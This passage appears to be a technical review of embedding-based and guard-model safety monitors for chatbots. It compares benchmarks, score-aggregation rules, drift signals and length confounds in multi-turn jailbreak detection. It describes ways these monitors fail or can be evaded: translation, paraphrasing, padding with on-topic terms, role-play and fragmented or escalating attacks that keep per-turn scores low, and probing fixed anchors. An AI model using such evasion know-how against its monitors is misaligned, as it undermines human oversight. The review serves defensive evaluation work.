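| Second prompt-injection set | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Detection held up best on the second prompt-injection set, where the attacks follow familiar templates, and mostly failed on Aegis 2.0, which contains many kinds of unsafe content. The detector caught only 3.3 per cent of the harmful Aegis prompts even in English, so translation didn't cause the failure. Detection varied much more between benchmarks than between languages, which suggests that the main problem is the codebook's coverage.

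How much translation lowers the AUC is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. A second table gives AUCs of 0.977 to 0.991 for the translated prompts of the second prompt-injection set, with the same encoder. In that table, translation lowers the AUC for this set by almost nothing, while in the first it lowers it by up to 0.15. The two tables also give different AUCs for JailbreakBench in English, 0.618 and 0.719, so the apparent improvement after translation may not be real.

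With some encoders, translation mattered more when false positives had to be rare. On the first benchmark, multilingual-e5-large caught 24.4 per cent of harmful prompts in English, almost as many as BGE-M3. On the Chinese translations from M2M100, it caught 4.8 per cent, while BGE-M3 caught 21.6 per cent. Their AUCs on those prompts were much closer, at 0.733 and 0.781. An operator who chose an encoder by AUC alone could miss this difference.

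Translation also lowered the similarities. To keep the false positive rate near 1 per cent on the first benchmark, Alanova and colleagues had to set the BGE-M3 threshold at 0.79 for English but between 0.73 and 0.75 for the translations. With one threshold for all languages, a harmful-only reference will therefore tend to miss more attacks in languages other than its own, and a safe-only reference may raise more false alarms in them, as Feng and colleagues' combined detector did in Swahili.

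Alanova and colleagues also tested the filter in front of three language models. On average, it reduced successful attacks by 96.2 per cent on the first benchmark, 50.0 on the second, 43.7 on JailbreakBench and 18.6 on Aegis. The first figure is hard to reconcile with a detector that catches about a fifth of translated attacks. Going by the published counts for one model, only 8 of 500 harmful prompts translated into Russian by M2M100 got past the filter, whereas about 390 would have done so at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

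This test must therefore have used a much looser threshold. The paper mentions a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, but on the first benchmark even 0.725 wrongly flagged 28.4 per cent of harmless English prompts. The 96.2 per cent reduction probably came with a great many false alarms.

All the translated attacks began as English prompts. People who write in Russian or Arabic may use idioms and refer to local subjects that no English codebook contains, and the study doesn't test such prompts.

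### Chinese messages and altered characters

Li and colleagues report a much better result for Chinese. HoloAegis reached an AUC of 0.975 on 10,000 messages from ChiFraud, a benchmark of Chinese fraud messages, even though its encoder was trained mainly on English. But the anchors were Chinese too, so the detector never had to match a Chinese message with an English one. The encoder separated fraudulent from ordinary Chinese text, but it could have done so from recurring characters or phrases without representing much of their meaning. Fraud messages may also resemble each other more than harmful requests in general do. The test therefore doesn't contradict the English codebook's weak results on varied material.

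Li and colleagues also tested misspelled but readable text, made by substituting characters at a rate of 25 per cent. The AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.881 with 300 anchors per side, and from 0.955 to 0.884 with all the reference texts. Averaging the exemplars therefore gave no protection against changes in the message itself, and they revised an earlier claim about robustness to noise. They ran the test only once, so the small difference between the two drops means little.

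The anchors stay fixed between updates, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could infer the anchors' positions by probing.

### Extra words from the right subject

Another kind of rewording adds words around the request without changing it. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, studied this for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. The operator wants a filter that refuses unrelated questions before they reach an expensive language model, even when those questions contain terms from export regulation.

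Rzepka and colleagues compared two filters. One averages the embeddings of 86 genuine export-control questions and refuses any query whose cosine similarity to this centroid is too low. The other is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, trained on the same 86 questions and 86 unrelated ones. They added one to five random terms from a trade-control vocabulary to unrelated queries and tested both filters on the results. The table gives the share of 336 queries with five added terms that each filter refused.

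| Encoder | Centroid | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 100.0% | 51.5% |
| bert-base-japanese | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| bge-m3 | 28.6% | 70.2% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 19.6% | 56.5% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 8.9% | 68.5% |

With four of the five encoders, the centroid refused fewer of the 336 queries than the classifier did, however many terms were added. With the fifth and largest, bge-multilingual-gemma2, the centroid refused at least 98.5 per cent at every number of terms, while the classifier's refusals fell from 98.2 per cent with one term to 51.5 per cent with five. A smaller set of 34 queries gave much the same result, except that the centroid also did better with bert-base-japanese after four or five added terms. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid is more robust, and suggest that it works as a purity filter because any added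 text moves a query away from the tight cluster of genuine questions. That explanation can't hold in general, because with most of the encoders the added terms moved queries towards the centroid.

Rzepka and colleagues report only how often the filters refused unrelated queries, so a filter that refused everything would also score a perfect 100 per cent. That extreme is unlikely, because they chose the centroid's threshold for accuracy on the training questions. But they had no separate set of genuine questions to measure how often the filter refuses people it should help.

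Their test in English has a similar gap. They translated the 34 unrelated queries into English, and the centroid filter refused all of them with three of the five encoders. One of those three was trained only on Japanese, so with that encoder the filter could have refused the queries simply because they were in English. Showing that the filter recognises topics across languages would also require it to accept genuine export-control questions in English. And since the filter's task is to recognise a subject, the study provides little evidence about detecting harm.

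### Models that read the text change their verdicts too

Guard models read the whole text, but their verdicts can still change when it is reworded. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six of them by paraphrasing the assistant's replies and counting the replies for which at least one paraphrase got a different verdict from the original. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

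How often the verdict flipped depended on the original score. For replies that the guard models had confidently rated safe, with a score of at least 0.75, fewer than 1 per cent of verdicts flipped. For replies that scored between 0.25 and 0.75, 24 to 83 per cent of verdicts flipped, depending on the model. For replies confidently rated unsafe, 36 to 75 per cent flipped. This is more worrying, because a paraphrase could get a harmful reply past the guard model.

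Pinneri and Louizos also give averages of 28 to 51 per cent, but these weight the three groups equally, regardless of how many replies each contains. If most replies to a chatbot's users are confidently safe, the share of all verdicts that flip would be far lower. Several of the rates for confidently unsafe replies are round numbers such as 50 and 75 per cent, which suggests there were few such replies.

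Some flips may also be justified, because the paraphrase may have changed the meaning. In a separate test, the language model that checked the paraphrases was right only 64 per cent of the time when it accepted a pair as equivalent, although a stricter cut-off on its confidence raised this above 90 per cent. But rewriting the replies in a distinctive style, such as legal language or pirate talk, flipped 6 to 49 per cent of even the confidently safe verdicts.

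Training can reduce the problem. Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of a reply a common target score, and the average flip rate fell to between 7 and 25 per cent. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose slightly for five of the six models. When they used the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the target, the models became very consistent, but partly by rating nearly everything as safe, and their accuracy fell. Similarly, an encoder that gave every text the same embedding would be consistent but couldn't separate safe text from unsafe. The method that worked best chose a cautious target based on how the scores were distributed.

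Chatbots' refusals can also depend on phrasing. In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from existing benchmarks to build ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts intended to be harmless. Nine language models refused between 1.9 and 62.2 per cent of the prompts, and the two Llama 2 models refused far more than the rest.

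For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and computed a "confusion" score from differences in the model's internal word vectors, its predictions and its uncertainty. Between 0.4 and 50.1 per cent of refusals scored above the threshold for severe confusion. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7 per cent of prompts, but 40.9 per cent of Mistral's refusals were above the threshold, compared with only 0.4 per cent of Qwen's.

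The score behind these percentages rises as the refused and accepted prompts differ more inside the model, so it isn't a flip rate, and a high value could also mean that the two prompts weren't very alike. Anonto and colleagues checked that each paraphrase kept the intent of the original by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 between the MiniLM embeddings of the two. A prompt with a changed intent could easily pass that check, in which case treating it differently might be right.

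Guard models are therefore sensitive to wording too, but none of these studies shows whether cosine scores are more or less sensitive. The studies report a drop in AUC, a flip rate over sets of paraphrases and a confusion score, which are not on a common scale. A study comparing the two kinds of detector would have to test both on the same checked paraphrases, with thresholds set to the same false positive rate, and count how often each one's classification changes.

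## How are the turns combined into one score?

Most of the results so far concern a single message or reply. A conversation contains many, so a monitor's designer must also decide which text to embed and how to combine the results into one score.

### Whole transcript, summary or single turns

The monitor can join all the messages and embed them as one text, which preserves context. A message such as "And the second one?" means little without the reply before it. But joined text takes more computation to process. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of 24 turns of 256 tokens each. Joined, they make 6,144 tokens, and a standard encoder makes about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer because it compares every token with every other. Encoding the turns separately takes about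 1.6 million, and the monitor can store each embedding and reuse it when the next message arrives.

A running summary, rewritten after each turn, would be short enough for any encoder. But the monitor would need much more compute if a language model had to write the summary, and a request that the summary left out couldn't affect the score.

The designer must also choose whose words to include. Liu and colleagues' Semantic Router scores only the user's messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) does the same, in order to stop a harmful reply before the model writes it, but this misses evidence that appears only in the reply. Including both speakers adds that evidence, but a refusal may be close to a harmful exemplar because it names the forbidden act. Hu and colleagues' trained detector uses both speakers and marks who wrote each turn. A monitor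 that simply averages unmarked turns loses that distinction.

### The part the encoder never reads

Joined text can also exceed the encoder's default limit, which is 256 tokens for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 384 for all-mpnet-base-v2, the other sentence encoder in Kadadekar's audit. At these limits, the encoders process only the first 4 and 6 per cent, respectively, of a 6,144-token transcript. Once a transcript passes the limit, new messages no longer change its embedding, so a monitor that compares the embeddings before and after each turn will report zero drift for the rest of the conversation.

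The limit is a setting that is easy to get wrong. In a Hugging Face post, *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, luciancap001 noticed that MiniLM's tokenizer allowed twice the length stated in the documentation. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which compares encoders on scientific abstracts, uses 256 tokens as MiniLM's main setting and tests 512 separately. An operator can test both limits on stored conversations to see whether the cut-off affects the scores.

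Hu and colleagues limit each turn to 256 tokens and keep only the latest 24 turns, so their detector misses the end of any longer message and the start of any longer conversation. Splitting long messages into pieces would preserve their endings but produce more embeddings to combine.

### One bad turn among many

Even when the encoder processes every turn, a single turn may have little influence on the embedding of the whole conversation. Suppose nine harmless messages all have the embedding (1, 0) and one harmful message has the embedding (0, 1). Their average is (0.9, 0.1). The harmful message has a cosine similarity of 1 to an identical exemplar, but the average has a similarity of only 0.11.

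Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive a general formula for this dilution. If k unit-length embeddings have an average cosine distance C between pairs, then their average distance from their own pooled embedding is

1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

The formula gives about 0.32 for ten messages with C = 0.6, and 0 for ten identical messages. The more varied the messages, the less the pooled embedding resembles any of them. The formula is exact when a program averages separate embeddings, but an encoder that reads joined text combines the messages in a more complicated way. To test that case, Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences from scientific papers and embedded each group as one text. The variety of the sentences had a rank correlation of 0.88 with their distance from the joined text, so real encoders dilute individual messages in much the same way as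 averaging does.

Researchers disagree about whether length itself also affects the embedding. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words. As length increased across this range, the average cosine similarity between pairs rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE-base but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with all-mpnet-base-v2. A threshold that suits short messages may therefore be wrong for long ones with one encoder but still work with another.

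*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concluded instead that length alone is unlikely to shift cosine similarity much, because it found no strong correlation between length and any single embedding component across 4,410 texts. But weak correlations in many components can add up. With BGE-base, Liu and Shu found a correlation of 0.60 between the logarithm of a comment's length and its similarity to the average direction of all the comments, a relationship that testing one component at a time could miss.

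Gao and colleagues argue that the cause is the variety of meaning within a text, not its length. Liu and Shu's test doesn't rule this out, because the longer versions of a comment also contain more content. The distinction matters little for a monitor, because a transcript usually becomes more varied as it grows. Neither study measured how similar a long transcript is to short exemplars, which is the comparison the monitor would make.

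### Six rules, two conversations

If the monitor scores each turn separately, it needs a rule for combining the scores. Let s₁, …, s_T be the harm scores of T turns, where a higher score means more suspicion.

- The last-turn score is s_T and ignores everything earlier.
- The maximum is the highest of the scores.
- The mean is their sum divided by T.
- A sliding window takes the mean of the latest few scores, here three.
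- An exponential moving average starts at m₁ = s₁ and then updates by m_t = αs_t + (1 − α)m_{t−1}, so the influence of old turns fades gradually. The constant α is the weight on each new turn.
- The fast-slow difference subtracts a moving average with a small α from one with a large α. It is high when recent scores exceed the conversation's longer-term level.

In two invented conversations, A's scores have one sharp peak (0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60, 0.20, 0.15), while B's rise steadily (0.10, 0.16, 0.22, 0.28, 0.34, 0.40). The moving average uses α = 0.5, and the fast-slow difference uses α = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

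| Rule | A, after the last turn | B, after the last turn | A, highest at any turn | B, highest at any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Window of three | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Moving average | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Fast-slow difference | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

After the last turn, A looks worse under the maximum, and B looks worse under the other five rules. If a live monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score crosses a threshold, the alarm depends on the highest score at any turn, and by that measure A looks worse under every rule except the sliding window. A study that scores conversations only after they end may therefore rank them differently from a live monitor that uses the same formula.

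The mean and the maximum also ignore order. If B ran backwards, from 0.40 down to 0.10, both would stay the same, while the final moving average would fall from 0.34 to 0.16. Hu and colleagues found their detector performed significantly worse when they replaced the component that relates turns to each other with an average of the turns' embeddings.

HoloAegis's drift alert averages the embeddings instead of the scores. Suppose a conversation has stayed at (1, 0) for a long time and then moves to (0, 1), and each new turn again has a weight of 0.5 in the fast average and 0.1 in the slow one. After one turn in the new position, the cosine distance between the two averages is 0.22. It rises to about 0.5 over the next two turns, then falls back towards zero as the slow average catches up, so it measures only recent movement.

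### Must an attack contain an adversarial message?

The Semantic Router's use of the maximum depends on two claims by Liu and colleagues, that an attack needs at least one adversarial message and that this message will score high. If both are true, the maximum is a good choice, because harmless messages before and after the adversarial one can't lower the score.

An attack doesn't need an adversarial message when the harm comes from combining answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates harm expressed in a single message from harm that exists only in several messages taken together. In one of its test sets, the parts of a harmful task alternate with unrelated, harmless requests. A stalker, for example, might ask which gyms near a certain office open early, how to find public routes on a running app, and which bus serves a particular street. Only the combination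 shows that he is reconstructing one woman's routine. Each question is ordinary and scores low, so taking the highest of the three scores also gives a low result.

Liu and colleagues say that taking the maximum score across turns is meant for gradual attacks in which each message may score below the threshold. If they mean the same score and threshold, the rule can't catch these attacks, because when every score is below the threshold, the maximum is too. It can help only if at least one message reaches the threshold, or if the messages passed some other filter.

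*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that a weighted average of equal scores equals that score, however many turns there are, and that no weighted average can exceed the highest score it includes. Corll's own rule adds to the maximum score when suspicious messages recur, but it still depends on messages that look suspicious. It scores messages by matching known phrases, and it detected none of the attacks in two collections of innocuously worded attacks.

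Sheta and Masoudi come closest to testing the claim that an adversarial message will score high, although they don't use text embeddings. Their detector pairs the user's text with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and computes a gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. It then takes the cosine between this gradient and the average gradient for known harmful prompts. They scored each user message and windows of several messages joined together, and kept the highest score.

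On 537 multi-turn attacks written by people, the best window gave an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic. With 2,000 real harmless conversations of similar length instead, the AUC fell to 0.76, and a threshold chosen on the synthetic data flagged more than 90 per cent of them. So the maximum detects something in human-written attacks, but ordinary users also write messages that score high.

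The result was worse for Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates from innocuous requests. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, scoring single messages gave an AUC of 0.502, and with longer windows the attacks tended to score below ordinary conversations. The AUC rose to 0.586 when Sheta and Masoudi added 51 failed runs, each of which left only the original, openly harmful request. The detector was better at identifying openly harmful requests than attacks that avoided making them. A text encoder might produce different scores for the same conversations, but these results give no reason to assume that a successful attack must contain a high-scoring message.

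### A maximum never falls

A new message can raise the maximum but can't lower it. This is useful when a user makes a harmful request early and then changes the subject. But if one message is wrongly given a high score, the maximum stays high for the rest of the conversation, unless the monitor drops old turns.

False alarms therefore accumulate. If each harmless message has a probability p of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the probability that a harmless conversation of n messages triggers an alarm is

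1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 1 per cent chance of a false positive and errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent in a conversation of 10 messages and 39 per cent in one of 50. Messages in one conversation usually share a subject and a style, so their errors aren't independent and the real figure will often be lower, but a false positive rate measured on single messages still doesn't apply to whole conversations. Sheta and Masoudi recommend thresholds that depend on conversation length.

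Qiu and Li used their trained encoder to test a rule that flags a conversation if any turn crosses the threshold. The rule wrongly flagged 51.22 per cent of harmless conversations when they scored each user message alone, but only 21.95 per cent when they scored each message together with all the user's earlier ones. Overall accuracy was also higher with the second method. About half of these harmless conversations deliberately contained harmful vocabulary, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. Qiu and Li had also calibrated the threshold on complete prompts, which differ from the short fragments in the test.

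Sheta and Masoudi found the reverse in their main experiment, where detection worked best on single messages and got worse as more were joined. The difference may be due to the attacks. Those in Qiu and Li's data spread a cipher and its instructions over several turns, so no single turn contains the whole attack. Many human-written attacks include a message that is suspicious by itself, and joining it to others makes it harder to detect. But when Sheta and Masoudi switched to another language model, the full history worked best, although detection was close to chance. The best amount of context therefore seems to depend on both the attack and the model.

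### A small test of moving averages

Li and colleagues compared several ways of combining turns on 496 conversations, using HoloAegis's frozen encoder:

| Method | AUC | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn | 0.656 | 0.562–0.737 |
| Window of three turns | 0.636 | 0.545–0.732 |
| Single moving average | 0.684 | 0.605–0.775 |
| Fast-slow difference | 0.730 | 0.647–0.810 |

The fast-slow difference did best, but the four methods' intervals overlap widely, and Li and colleagues call the result a promising signal rather than a decisive advantage. The overlap doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. Because all four scored the same conversations, testing the differences between them directly would be more informative than comparing their separate intervals.

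These AUCs also don't come from cosine distance alone. Every method passed its features to a logistic layer, a simple classifier that learns from labelled conversations how much weight to give each feature. If the layer received only the distance between the two averages, it could only keep or reverse the ranking of conversations. If it received many components of the embeddings, it could learn which directions in the space go with attacks, and that training would account for some of the AUC. Li and colleagues don't say which it received, where the conversations came from or how long they were. They also left the maximum out of the comparison, so the test can't show whether moving averages do better than the Semantic Router's rule.

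## Does growing distance reveal an attack or only a change of subject?

A session anchor contains no information about harm, so a monitor that relies on it can flag a harmless user who changes the subject and miss a harmful user who stays on the same subject.

Suppose one user plans a weekend in Lisbon and then asks for help with a letter to a landlord, while another asks how locks work and then how to open a neighbour's door without leaving marks. The first conversation might end at a cosine distance of 0.8 from its session anchor and the second at 0.3. Any threshold low enough to flag the second conversation would also flag the first. A rule that flagged small distances instead would catch every conversation that stays on one subject.

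Distance from the opening is therefore useful only if attacks usually move further than harmless conversations. A study testing this needs both kinds of conversation, and they should be similar in subject and length.

### How far do harmless conversations move?

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) analysed 452 spoken conversations about feminism between people and GPT-4o. In one group the model had no assigned view, in another it was told to maintain that feminism had gone too far, and in the third that it had not gone far enough. They embedded each turn with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and measured its cosine distance from the opening, defined as each speaker's first three turns.

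In all three groups, the users moved further from the opening than the model did, even though the assigned topic never changed and nobody was attacking the model. The distance stayed fairly steady when the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but kept growing when it argued that feminism had gone too far. So an instruction from whoever runs the chatbot can change how much a conversation drifts.

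Greater drift didn't come with greater influence on people's opinions either. Compared with a control group that had no conversation, opinions shifted by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale in the "not far enough" group, where the distance was steady, and by only 0.38 points in the "too far" group, where it kept growing. Three groups are too few to establish a relationship, and Frantzi and colleagues describe the embedding analysis as exploratory.

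A conversation can also change noticeably without much change in its content. In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 15,727 conversations, each with six prompts and replies, in which a user requests a short piece of writing and then asks for revisions. In one, a tweet about recovery and resilience becomes more formal, then shorter, then more casual, and then gains a metaphor about a growing tree.

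In this dataset, "drift" means that the user asked for a change of style or tone, and it is not measured by cosine distance. Kotalawala and colleagues compared the replies automatically and found that these requests changed the wording but preserved semantic similarity. A conversation with many such requests may therefore move little in embedding space. The conversations concern emails, greetings and social media posts, so they don't show whether growing hostility or pressure from a user would be equally hard to detect.

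### Comparing attacks with harmless twins

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested distance from a session anchor directly. They study what they call Conversational Risk Accumulation, in which a conversation becomes unsafe although each of its turns looks acceptable. Their definition has three conditions:

1. The conversation as a whole violates a safety policy.
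2. A detector that scores each turn separately gives every turn a risk below its threshold τ.
3. Some score that also uses the earlier turns reaches its own threshold θ.

The third condition adds little because, without limits on what counts as a score, someone could always construct one that reaches the threshold. The second makes the definition depend on the detector, so the same conversation can qualify with a weak single-turn filter but not with a better one.

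Their drift signal is

S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, e_t)

where e₀ is the embedding of the user's declared purpose at the start and e_t is the embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn t. They combine it with two other signals. One estimates how much sensitive information the replies have revealed about particular people, places and organisations. The other rises when the model's refusals become less frequent. The untrained combination is a weighted average with weights of 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for information and 0.20 for refusals, after rescaling the drift and refusal signals. The highest value at any turn becomes the score of the conversation.

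The test used 600 pairs of generated conversations, each with one harmful and one harmless conversation on matching topics. Every conversation has eight user turns, so length can't be used to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The harmful conversations use three kinds of attack. In fragmentation, the user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. In conditioning, the user gradually makes the model less likely to refuse. In aggregation, the user collects facts about a person that are harmless separately but sensitive together.

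The table gives AUCs on the test conversations, 240 in each version of the benchmark. For the paraphrased version, a language model reworded the sentences the program uses to build the conversations.

| Score | All | Fragmentation | Conditioning | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alone, original | 0.553 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Drift alone, paraphrased | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.936 | 0.313 |
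| Untrained combination, original | 0.598 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| Combination without drift, original | 0.672 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.678 |

Drift alone was barely better than chance overall, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.482 to 0.636, includes chance. This average combines two opposite results. Drift separated fragmentation and conditioning attacks from their harmless twins almost perfectly, but it ranked every aggregation attack below every harmless twin.

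Mishra and colleagues attribute the aggregation result to the information signal. The harmless twins discuss famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the program that looks for names finds more names in them than in attacks on invented people. That can't explain the drift signal's AUC of 0.000, because the drift signal doesn't count names. Drift was the main cause of the reversal, since removing it from the combination raised the AUC for aggregation from 0.159 to 0.678, while removing the information signal lowered it to 0.000. One possible reason is that someone building a profile of one person keeps returning to the same subject, but the study doesn't test this.

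The AUC values are probably so extreme largely because the program made the conversations by filling in a small stock of fixed sentences, so all the attacks of one kind follow nearly the same path. If that path ends slightly further from its opening than the twins' path does, the AUC will be close to 1, and if it ends slightly nearer, close to 0. Paraphrasing made the results less extreme but didn't change their direction.

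An operator who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect can't choose in advance whether a larger or smaller distance should count as a warning. Kadadekar found the same problem with distance from the safe centroid, where the correct sign differed between collections of replies. The untrained combination didn't solve it. With a threshold set to catch 90 per cent of attacks, it flagged 66.7 per cent of the harmless twins. Its AUC was higher without the drift signal, although the confidence intervals overlap.

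Mishra and colleagues later added two kinds of attack designed to keep drift low. In one, the user establishes a fictional character and then makes a harmful request within the role. In the other, long harmless turns surround the harmful one. The drift signal still had some value against these attacks, with AUCs of 0.653 and 0.792 respectively. On aggregation attacks it was again inverted, with an AUC of 0.204.

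### What a trained model learned from the same conversations

The conversations do contain enough evidence to tell attacks from twins. The language model GPT-4o-mini read the full transcripts and separated the two perfectly in both the original and the paraphrased versions.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, on eight numbers per turn, including the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn's position and the score of an ordinary single-turn filter. The network processes the turns in order and learns from labelled conversations how to weigh the numbers. Its AUC was 0.993 on the original benchmark and 0.829 on the paraphrased one, after retraining. A second version of the network, trained to disregard the kind of attack, scored 0.919 on both benchmarks.

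CRA-Net had trouble detecting some kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. When Mishra and colleagues left out one kind at a time on the original benchmark, the AUC for the missing kind was 1.000 for conditioning, 0.447 for fragmentation and 0.000 for aggregation. Much of what the network had learned was therefore specific to the attacks it was trained on.

### When the number of turns gives the answer away

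The eight-turn design matters because a conversation's distance from its opening depends on how many turns it has had. If the harmful conversations in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, a detector can succeed by measuring length. CoSafe is an extreme example of this length confound.

CoSafe is a collection of attacks in which later messages refer back to earlier ones. Mishra and colleagues used a public set of 1,800 conversations based on it. All 750 gradual attacks (the positive class) have three user turns, and all 1,050 conversations in the negative class have one, so counting turns alone gives an AUC of 1.0. The drift signal also scored 1.0 and the untrained combination 0.9999, but a one-turn conversation cannot drift from its opening, so neither result is evidence that these scores detect harm.

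The negative class includes many direct attacks made in a single message, so a judge that recognises harm should find it in both classes. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.659 when it judged the transcripts. On this dataset, a good safety judge can score lower than a program that only counts messages up to three.

To remove the confound, Mishra and colleagues kept the 750 gradual attacks and replaced the negative class with 132 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats. Like the attacks, each conversation had three user turns. The AUC of the untrained combination fell from 0.9999 to 0.083, so it ranked nearly every attack below a typical harmless conversation. Mishra and colleagues explain that the drift signal measures topic variety, and that ordinary users cover more varied topics in three turns than these attackers do.

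That explanation fits the two errors described at the start, but it is incomplete. In a larger test with 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations, drift alone had an AUC of 0.616, slightly better than chance, while drift combined with the other signals had an AUC of 0.063, far below chance. If both tests computed drift in the same way, the other signals must have caused much of the reversal. The table compares results on this larger human-written set with those on the synthetic, paraphrased conversations.

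| Detector | AUC, synthetic | AUC, human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Untrained combination | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, trained to disregard the kind of attack | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The two guard models read the whole transcript and had no training on the benchmark. Their synthetic results come from the larger set with five kinds of attack. Llama Guard did much worse on the human-written attacks than on the synthetic ones, so a high score on synthetic conversations doesn't reliably predict performance on real ones.

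CRA-Net's result on human-written attacks is encouraging because it was trained only on synthetic conversations. But the attacks and the harmless conversations come from different collections, and CRA-Net receives the length of each reply as an input, so some of its advantage could come from differences in how the two collections were made. The paper also reports that Qwen3Guard flagged every harmless conversation at the threshold that caught 90 per cent of attacks, which is impossible with an AUC of 0.997.

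The thresholds carried over much less well than the AUCs. At the threshold chosen on synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7 per cent of the human-written attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8 per cent. The two versions of CRA-Net trained on all five kinds of attack, with thresholds set to catch 90 per cent of the synthetic ones, flagged 80 and 100 per cent of 1,000 harmless ShareGPT conversations. Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ordinary conversations instead. Without such data, a detector with a good AUC could miss most attacks or raise almost only false alarms.

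### Successful attacks are shorter

The way an attack works can also create a length confound. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) simulated 7,525 attacks with Crescendo, the escalating method that Sheta and Masoudi also tested. One language model wrote the attacker's messages, one of four target models answered them, and another model judged each reply. An attack succeeded and stopped as soon as the judge's score passed 0.8, and failed if this hadn't happened after eight turns. About 70 per cent succeeded.

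PsychoPass doesn't compare a conversation with safe or harmful examples. It embeds every message from both speakers, treats the embeddings v₁, …, v_N as points on a path, and calculates features of the path's shape. One is the total length of the path,

L = Σ ‖v_{i+1} − v_i‖

and another is the straight-line distance between its ends, ‖v_N − v₁‖. Others describe how single coordinates change over time, such as the longest run of messages over which a coordinate never rises. Two simple classifiers then learn from these features to predict whether the attack succeeded.

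The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.991 on conversations of any length. Failed attacks always had eight turns, while successful ones averaged 3.3, so the number of turns nearly determines the outcome. Removing this number from the features made no difference, because path length grows with the number of turns. Even if every step had a length of 1, an eight-turn attack with 16 messages would have a path length of 15, and a three-turn attack with six messages would have a path length of 5.

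A live monitor couldn't use this clue, because at the third turn it cannot determine whether the conversation is about to end or will continue to the eighth.

Ozmen and Majumdar therefore repeated the test on the first six turns only, which left 2,926 conversations. The AUCs, averaged over ten random divisions of the data, were much lower:

| Encoder | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
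| Semantic (a language-model encoder) | 0.672 | 0.653 |
| Word counts | 0.700 | 0.680 |

When length is equal, distance predicts only weakly whether an attack will succeed. The classifiers were right about 29 to 32 per cent of the attacks they predicted would succeed, while 21.9 per cent of all the attacks in this set succeeded.

The set contains nearly all the failed attacks but, going by the published percentages, only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful ones. Most of the others succeeded before the sixth turn. The result therefore applies mainly to slow successes, and quick ones may follow a different path.

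### Does the path reflect meaning?

The word-count encoder did at least as well as the semantic one. It gives each word its own coordinate, so it treats "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated, and it gives more weight to words that occur in few messages. Ozmen and Majumdar regard its performance as an advantage, because a monitor wouldn't need an encoder that needs a lot of compute. But it also means the signal could come from changes in vocabulary between messages, without any representation of the attacker's intent.

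The classifiers may also have learned to recognise which model was answering. The success rate was 48 per cent against the most resistant target and 81 per cent against the least resistant, so a target's typical vocabulary or style could help predict the outcome. Training on three of the models and testing on the fourth would show how much this contributes.

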